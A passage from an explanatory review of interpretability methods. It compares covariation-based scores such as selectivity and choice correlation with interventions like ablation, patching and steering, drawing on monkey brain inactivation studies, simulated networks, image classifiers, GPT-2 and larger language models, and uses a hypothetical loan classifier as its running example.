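If covariation is a good guide to what a decision depends on, changing the features that covary most with the decision should also affect it most. Researchers have compared observational scores with interventions in brains, simulated networks and AI models, but their results are hard to combine because they used three different kinds of score.

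Selectivity is how much a feature's activation changes with some property of the input, such as the wealth of a postcode. Covariation with the output is how well the activation predicts the model's answers when the trials mix different inputs. CP and choice correlation measure covariation at fixed input, which is how well the activation predicts the answers when the relevant input is the same on every trial. These can differ widely for the same feature. In network A, the unused postcode feature is selective for local wealth, and it covaried with approval when the trials mixed two applicants, but not within either applicant's runs.

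### A brain area that predicts choices but seems dispensable

The clearest comparison in brains comes from Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, who combined recordings and inactivation experiments from monkeys that judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. The recordings covered 88 cells in area VIP and 129 in area MSTd. Cells in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading, but VIP cells had clearly larger choice correlations, meaning their activity covaried more strongly with the monkey's choices at fixed input. This held both when the monkeys felt the motion and when they only saw it. For felt motion, choice correlations in VIP were about 2.4 times as large as an optimal readout would produce, compared with about 1.1 times in MSTd.

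In separate experiments, researchers silenced each area with the drug muscimol. Silencing MSTd made the monkeys' judgements substantially less precise, while silencing VIP made no significant difference. The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, which might have explained the mismatch, so the team repeated the inactivation at VIP sites known to contain cells with high choice correlations. They got similar results.

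To reconcile the findings, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues treated each area as producing its own noisy estimate of the heading. The monkey's overall estimate is

a × (MSTd estimate) + (1 − a) × (VIP estimate),

and inactivating one area gives all the weight to the other. Two quite different sets of weights turned out to fit the data.

In one solution, the two areas' noise is independent and the brain relies too heavily on VIP. The noise variance is 15 for the MSTd estimate and 45 for the VIP estimate, yet MSTd gets only 0.8 times as much weight as VIP. If a is MSTd's share of the total weight, the overall variance is 15a² + 45(1 − a)². The monkey's threshold, the smallest heading angle it can reliably distinguish, is proportional to the square root of that variance.

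| Condition | Weight on MSTd | Weight on VIP | Variance | Threshold relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.44 | 0.56 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| VIP inactivated | 1 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.94 |
| MSTd inactivated | 0 | 1 | 45.0 | 1.63 |
| Best possible weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 11.3 | 0.82 |

Inactivating VIP takes away useful evidence, but it also takes away noise that had too much influence, and the two effects nearly cancel.

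In the other solution, VIP resembles the unused postcode feature in network C. The areas share noise, and MSTd has about 14 times as much weight as VIP. The noise variance of the MSTd estimate is 5, and its covariance with the VIP estimate is 10. Even if VIP had no weight, its choice correlations would be 10/5 = 2 times the optimal prediction, not far from the measured 2.4. Inactivating VIP makes little difference because the monkey barely uses it.

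Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues favour the second solution. The first relies on a noise model in which information keeps growing with the number of neurons, so the brain would discard more than 99% of the information in a population of 1,000. An animal that wasted so much should keep improving with practice, but thresholds usually level off within a few weeks. The first solution also requires the two areas to share almost no noise, which nobody had measured. These arguments are reasonable but indirect, and a more decisive test would be to inactivate VIP while recording from MSTd. Choice correlations in MSTd should roughly double if VIP normally has too much weight and stay about the same if it has too little.

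The first solution also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of whether a decision depends on something. If that solution is correct and the monkey is moving straight ahead, the monkey's estimates with and without VIP would have a correlation of only about 0.42. Its answer would therefore differ on about 36% of trials, even though its judgements would be no less precise overall. Experimenters can't replay a trial in a monkey to see this, but they can run an AI model on the same input with and without a feature. They should therefore count changed answers, or measure changes in the logit difference, instead of reporting only the change in accuracy.

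Both solutions predict a larger deficit from inactivating MSTd than the monkeys showed, perhaps because the drug silenced only part of the area or because a third area also contributes. Simple feedback from the decision doesn't explain the mismatch either. According to Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, such feedback would pull choice correlations towards the optimal prediction, but the correlations in VIP were about twice as large as that prediction.

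### Tuned units in simulated networks

In a simulated network, researchers can build in units that carry information without influencing anything. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, did this with a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another over time. The network's task was to remember two bits, each of which could be switched by an incoming pulse. Its memory is held in a few internal variables. With a single variable κ, the relation between the memory and the activation rᵢ of unit i is, in simplified form,

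rᵢ = tanh(mᵢκ) and κ = (1/N) × (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_N r_N),

where N is the number of units. The weight mᵢ determines how the unit responds to the memory, and nᵢ determines how much it contributes to the memory. A unit with a large m and an n of zero therefore follows the memory closely without affecting it.

Dinc and colleagues added 100 such units to a trained network. They also added random connections throughout, so the new units influenced the original units' activity and would have looked important in a wiring diagram. Disturbing the original units changed the network's memory, but after the added units were disturbed, the network quickly returned to its earlier activity with its memory unchanged.

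The experiment tested selectivity, but covariation at fixed input would probably fail in the same way. If noise made the memory vary between runs, the added units would vary with the memory and therefore with any output computed from it.

The experimenters had to add these idle units by hand. In networks trained on a similar task with three bits, they found few or no units that tracked the memory without contributing to it, though some units did neither. Training a network on one task is unlikely to produce tuned units that the task doesn't need. A language model learns many tasks at once, so a feature that is idle in one decision may exist because another decision depends on it.

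A network fitted to recordings from mice also relied on its tuned units. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 626 neurons in the brain's taste area while mice sampled mixtures of sugar and salt. After a delay, each mouse licked left or right to report which ingredient there was more of. Some neurons' activity followed the concentration of an ingredient. Other neurons' activity changed abruptly between mixtures that were mostly sugar and mixtures that were mostly salt, and the experimenters used the mice's mistakes to work out whether these neurons followed the taste or the upcoming choice.

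Lang and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on each session to reproduce the recorded activity and the mouse's choices. Only some of its units had to match recorded neurons. Silencing the units with concentration, taste or choice signals disrupted the network's performance, but many units with other patterns could be removed without affecting it.

The concentration and taste units were selected because they track the input. The choice units come closer to covariation at fixed input, because mistakes let us compare a neuron's activity between different choices about the same mixture. The result suggests that both kinds of score can find units that matter, but it compares whole groups and doesn't show that units with stronger signals matter more. The units were also silenced in the fitted network, which might use them differently from the mouse brain.

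### Selective units in image classifiers

Early work on image classifiers examined whether the units that respond selectively to a class, such as pandas, are the ones the network needs to recognise it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured each unit's overall activity and its selectivity for a class, defined as its average activation on images of that class minus its average on other images. They then divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by these two measures.

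For each group of units, the researchers trained a probe to identify the class and, separately, set all the group's activations to zero (ablation). They measured the damage from ablation by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. Probes worked best on highly selective units, whether the units responded more to the class or less. Ablation did the most damage in the group that was both highly selective for the class and highly active, and usually did far less in neighbouring groups, so selectivity alone was a weak guide to the damage. The damage also varied widely between classes. In AlexNet, the most thoroughly tested network, the correct class fell nearly 300 places in one case for bookcases, but never more than 60 for the junco, a bird.

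Hayne and colleagues tested selectivity and didn't measure how the units varied with the network's own answers. Overall activity may also matter partly because of the ablation itself. If a unit has activation r and readout weight w, setting it to zero changes a linear decision variable by w × r, so the change is larger for a more active unit with the same weight. Selectivity describes how r differs between classes and contains no information about w.

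A more recent method includes the missing factor. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated the contribution of each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter across an image, in a network called ResNet-50. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution to an output y is

activation × slope of y with respect to that activation.

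For an applicant with a postcode activation of 0.6, postcode contributes 0 to the logit difference in network A and 0.6 in network B. Melander and colleagues used a version of this calculation called integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several steps between a baseline and the actual input. They calculated contributions to the highest logit for 50,000 images and looked for sets of channels that tended to contribute together. For each class, they removed the main channels of the set most closely associated with it. They then repeated this with sets based on activations alone for comparison.

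Channels chosen by contribution were the better targets. Removing relatively few of them stopped the network from recognising the class, while accuracy on other classes changed much less. In one example, a small share of the channels accounted for most of the network's ability to recognise black widow spiders. With only the selected channels kept, the network could recognise the spiders but little else.

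This success is partly expected, because the slope used to calculate the contribution also largely determines the effect of a small ablation. But it suggests that scores based on activations fall short because they leave out what later layers do with a feature. Covariation at fixed input is an attempt to recover that information from how the output varies, without using slopes or interventions.

### Name features in GPT-2

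*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared selectivity with ablation in GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct name is "Mary". The decision variable was the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name in the sentence. This difference averaged about 3.7, and the model preferred the correct name on every test prompt.

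Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of layer 9 at the last word of the prompt to find candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features from a longer list, only a small share of which are active at once. This one had 1,024 features, of which about 87 were active on a typical prompt. Every name had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the answer than when it was the name to avoid.

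Munigety removed the ten most selective features one at a time. In the table, selectivity is a feature's average activation when its name is the answer, divided by its average activation when its name is the one to avoid. Removing a feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on average on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in logit difference when removed |
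|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.56, so the more selective features tended to have smaller effects. Munigety concludes that ranking features by selectivity may rank the wrong ones highly. That may be right, but ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. The negative correlation also depends on Sid, Eve and Adam, since it is about +0.49 among the other seven features.

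The effects are also uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, removing Sid's feature from ordinary prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.85 instead of 0.34. Because all ten features were chosen for being highly selective, the comparison also can't show whether selective features matter more than unselective ones.

Munigety also removed up to 15 selective features at once. The average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered about 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety takes this as evidence that the model has redundant ways of doing the task. But the features are specific to names, and the top ten belong to ten different names out of the 16 in the experiment. If each lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on one-sixteenth of the prompts, removing all ten should lower the average by about 0.42, close to the observed 0.39. The effect could be small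 because most prompts lost only about one relevant feature. Accuracy was also bound to change little, because the logit difference started far above zero.

A further test changed the wording of the prompts but kept the task the same. The features were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For Sid's feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. So if an auditor shows that a decision depends on a feature under one wording, they can't assume that it also does under another, even if the feature is just as active.

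This experiment can't be used to measure how well covariation at fixed input predicts the effect of an intervention. GPT-2 always preferred the correct name, so a feature that tracked the correct name also tracked the model's answer across prompts. Munigety found that each of the ten features perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain the name. To separate covariation at fixed input from selectivity, the experiment would have needed to start with a prompt that left the model close to undecided, then vary other details while holding the names fixed.

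### Studies of larger language models

In larger models, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied tool calls, and Cox and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions. Both groups measured how a direction relates to the model's own decisions and then steered along it. Their results show that covariation with the output can lead to effective interventions. But both measured covariation across different questions or requests, so they didn't test it with the input held fixed. Each also tested a direction built to predict the decision, so neither study shows whether features with stronger covariation have larger effects.

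Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, came closer to testing a ranking. They studied Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which solve mathematical problems better in English than in languages such as Thai and Korean. For problems that a model solved in English but failed in the other language, they used a sparse autoencoder to record which feature was most active at each word of the model's reasoning. Their candidates were features that were most active at some word in the correct English answers but never in the incorrect answers to the same problems.

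They ranked the candidates by the number of correct English answers they appeared in. They then discarded the top half, reasoning that very frequent features often reflect general writing patterns, and steered with features from the next 40%. Several control experiments on Gemma used 311 problems from the MATH500 benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems Gemma solved in each language.

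| Steering | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Most frequent candidates | 46.0 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |

Boosting the candidates that appeared most often in correct answers lowered accuracy in all three languages. One likely reason is that the ranking compares answers to the same problem in different languages, so it reflects association with English as well as with success. A feature that helps the model write English would appear often in the correct answers and rarely in the others, and boosting it could easily disrupt an answer in Korean.

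The gains from the selected features are small. The improvement in Korean was ten problems out of 311, and in Vietnamese the random features did slightly better. Song and colleagues also suppressed the selected features while Gemma worked in English, where it normally solved 56.9% of the problems. Suppressing the features chosen for Korean reduced this to 50.2%, while suppressing random features reduced it to 55.1%. This is better evidence that at least some of the selected features contribute to the model's success in English.

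None of these studies ranks a language model's features by covariation at fixed input and then checks the ranking by intervention. The experiments on VIP and MSTd make that comparison for two entire brain areas, and their results give little reason to trust rankings based on covariation.

### Dependences that an intervention can hide

When covariation and intervention disagree, the intervention isn't always right. Suppose a version of the loan classifier has one feature for the income shown on a payslip and another for the income shown on a bank statement. It uses whichever is larger:

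logit difference = max(payslip, bank statement) − 0.5.

For one applicant, the payslip activation varies between 0.9 and 1.1 across wordings, while the bank statement activation is always 0.8. The logit difference follows the payslip activation exactly, with a choice correlation of 1. If an auditor sets the payslip activation to zero, the logit difference depends on the bank statement activation instead. It falls only to 0.3, and the classifier still approves the loan. Setting only the bank statement activation to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero leads to a refusal.

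An auditor who ablated one feature at a time might conclude that income doesn't matter. Ablating groups of related features reduces this risk, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. Covariation can help the auditor choose which groups to ablate. Steering the payslip activation upwards would also reveal its role, because the logit difference would rise by the same amount.

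In other cases, a later part of the network responds to the removal. Suppose that removing a feature directly lowers the logit difference by 1, but a component in a later layer responds by adding 0.7. The total effect is a fall of only 0.3. To measure the direct effect, the researcher can hold the later component at its value from the normal run. The total effect indicates whether the decision would have been different without the feature, and the direct effect shows what the feature was contributing before the removal.

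Munigety describes one of GPT-2's attention heads (components that copy information between words) as a backup of this kind, because patching in its output from a run with the correct names moved the model away from the correct answer. This shows that the head normally pushes the model away from the answer. Showing that it acts as a backup would require removing the heads that push toward the answer and checking whether this head starts to do the same.

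Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues note that after an area is inactivated, the brain may also compensate by changing how much weight it gives to the others. An AI model's parameters normally stay fixed during an experiment, so any compensation must come from mechanisms the model already has.

The timing of an intervention can also hide a dependence. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues cite a modelling study in which silencing neurons just before a decision, when their activity was closely related to the choice, had less effect than silencing them near the start of the stimulus. The later silencing may have had less effect because the neurons had already contributed to the decision. The same could happen in a language model that reasons in writing, if a researcher removes a feature only after it has influenced the text.

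### Effects that an intervention can create

An ablation can also make a feature look important when its normal variation has no effect. Suppose another version of the loan classifier computes

logit difference = income + min(postcode, 3) − 4,

and that the postcode activation is between 4 and 6 for every real applicant. The middle term is then always 3, so no applicant gains or loses from living in a particular postcode. But setting the postcode activation to zero lowers the logit difference by 3 and would turn many approvals into refusals. The auditor would be right that the network depends on this activation being above 3, and wrong to infer that it treats applicants from different postcodes differently.

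Replacing the activation with its value from another applicant, which is called patching, would avoid the mistake because both values lie in the normal range. This is why researchers often prefer patching to setting a feature to zero. A realistic postcode value may still form an unrealistic combination with the applicant's income, but this is less likely if the patch comes from an applicant with similar finances.

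Interventions can also cause effects that have little to do with the chosen feature. In Song and colleagues' experiments, steering with random features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Korean and raised it by 4.1 in Vietnamese. Suppressing random features in English lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Suppressing the features selected for Thai lowered it by 2.9 points, so as much as 60% of that loss could have come from general disruption. Without the random controls, the whole loss would have been attributed to the selected features.

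Even in a matched control, the random features may be less active than the selected ones, so removing them changes the model's state less. A fairer control would use features with the same average activation, whose removal changes the state by the same amount. Measuring a specific decision also helps, because removing a feature that supports one answer should shift the logit difference towards the other answer, while a general disruption should lower the model's accuracy on many tasks.

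### How to test a ranking

A researcher could directly test covariation at fixed input in an open language model. They could take one borderline loan application, run the model on 1,000 wordings of it, and record the logit difference and every feature in one layer. They would use half of the runs to calculate each feature's choice correlation and readout weight, using the inversion described earlier. On the other half, they would intervene by replacing one feature's activation with its value from another wording of the same application, then measure how much the logit difference changed.

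If the readout is linear, the typical size of this change (its root mean square) is √2 × |w| × σ, where w is the feature's readout weight and σ is its standard deviation across wordings. The results for network C would be as follows.

| Feature | Choice correlation | Inferred weight | Typical change after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.89 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Savings | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
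| Postcode | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Here the inferred weights, unlike the choice correlations, predict the order of the effects. The weights might do worse in a real model, because many features overlap and later layers are nonlinear. The most informative comparisons would be between features with similar choice correlations but very different inferred weights. If intervening on each of these features had the same effect, the inversion would not improve the predictions.

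The researcher should also intervene on features with choice correlations near zero. Otherwise the test could find false alarms but not missed features, such as a postcode feature that the network uses only to cancel the effect of affluent wording. Testing more features makes it possible to detect a weaker correlation between score and effect. With ten features, the correlation must be above about 0.63 to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level, but with 100 independent features, 0.20 is enough. Testing 100 features on 100 wordings each would take 10,000 altered runs, in addition to the original 1,000.
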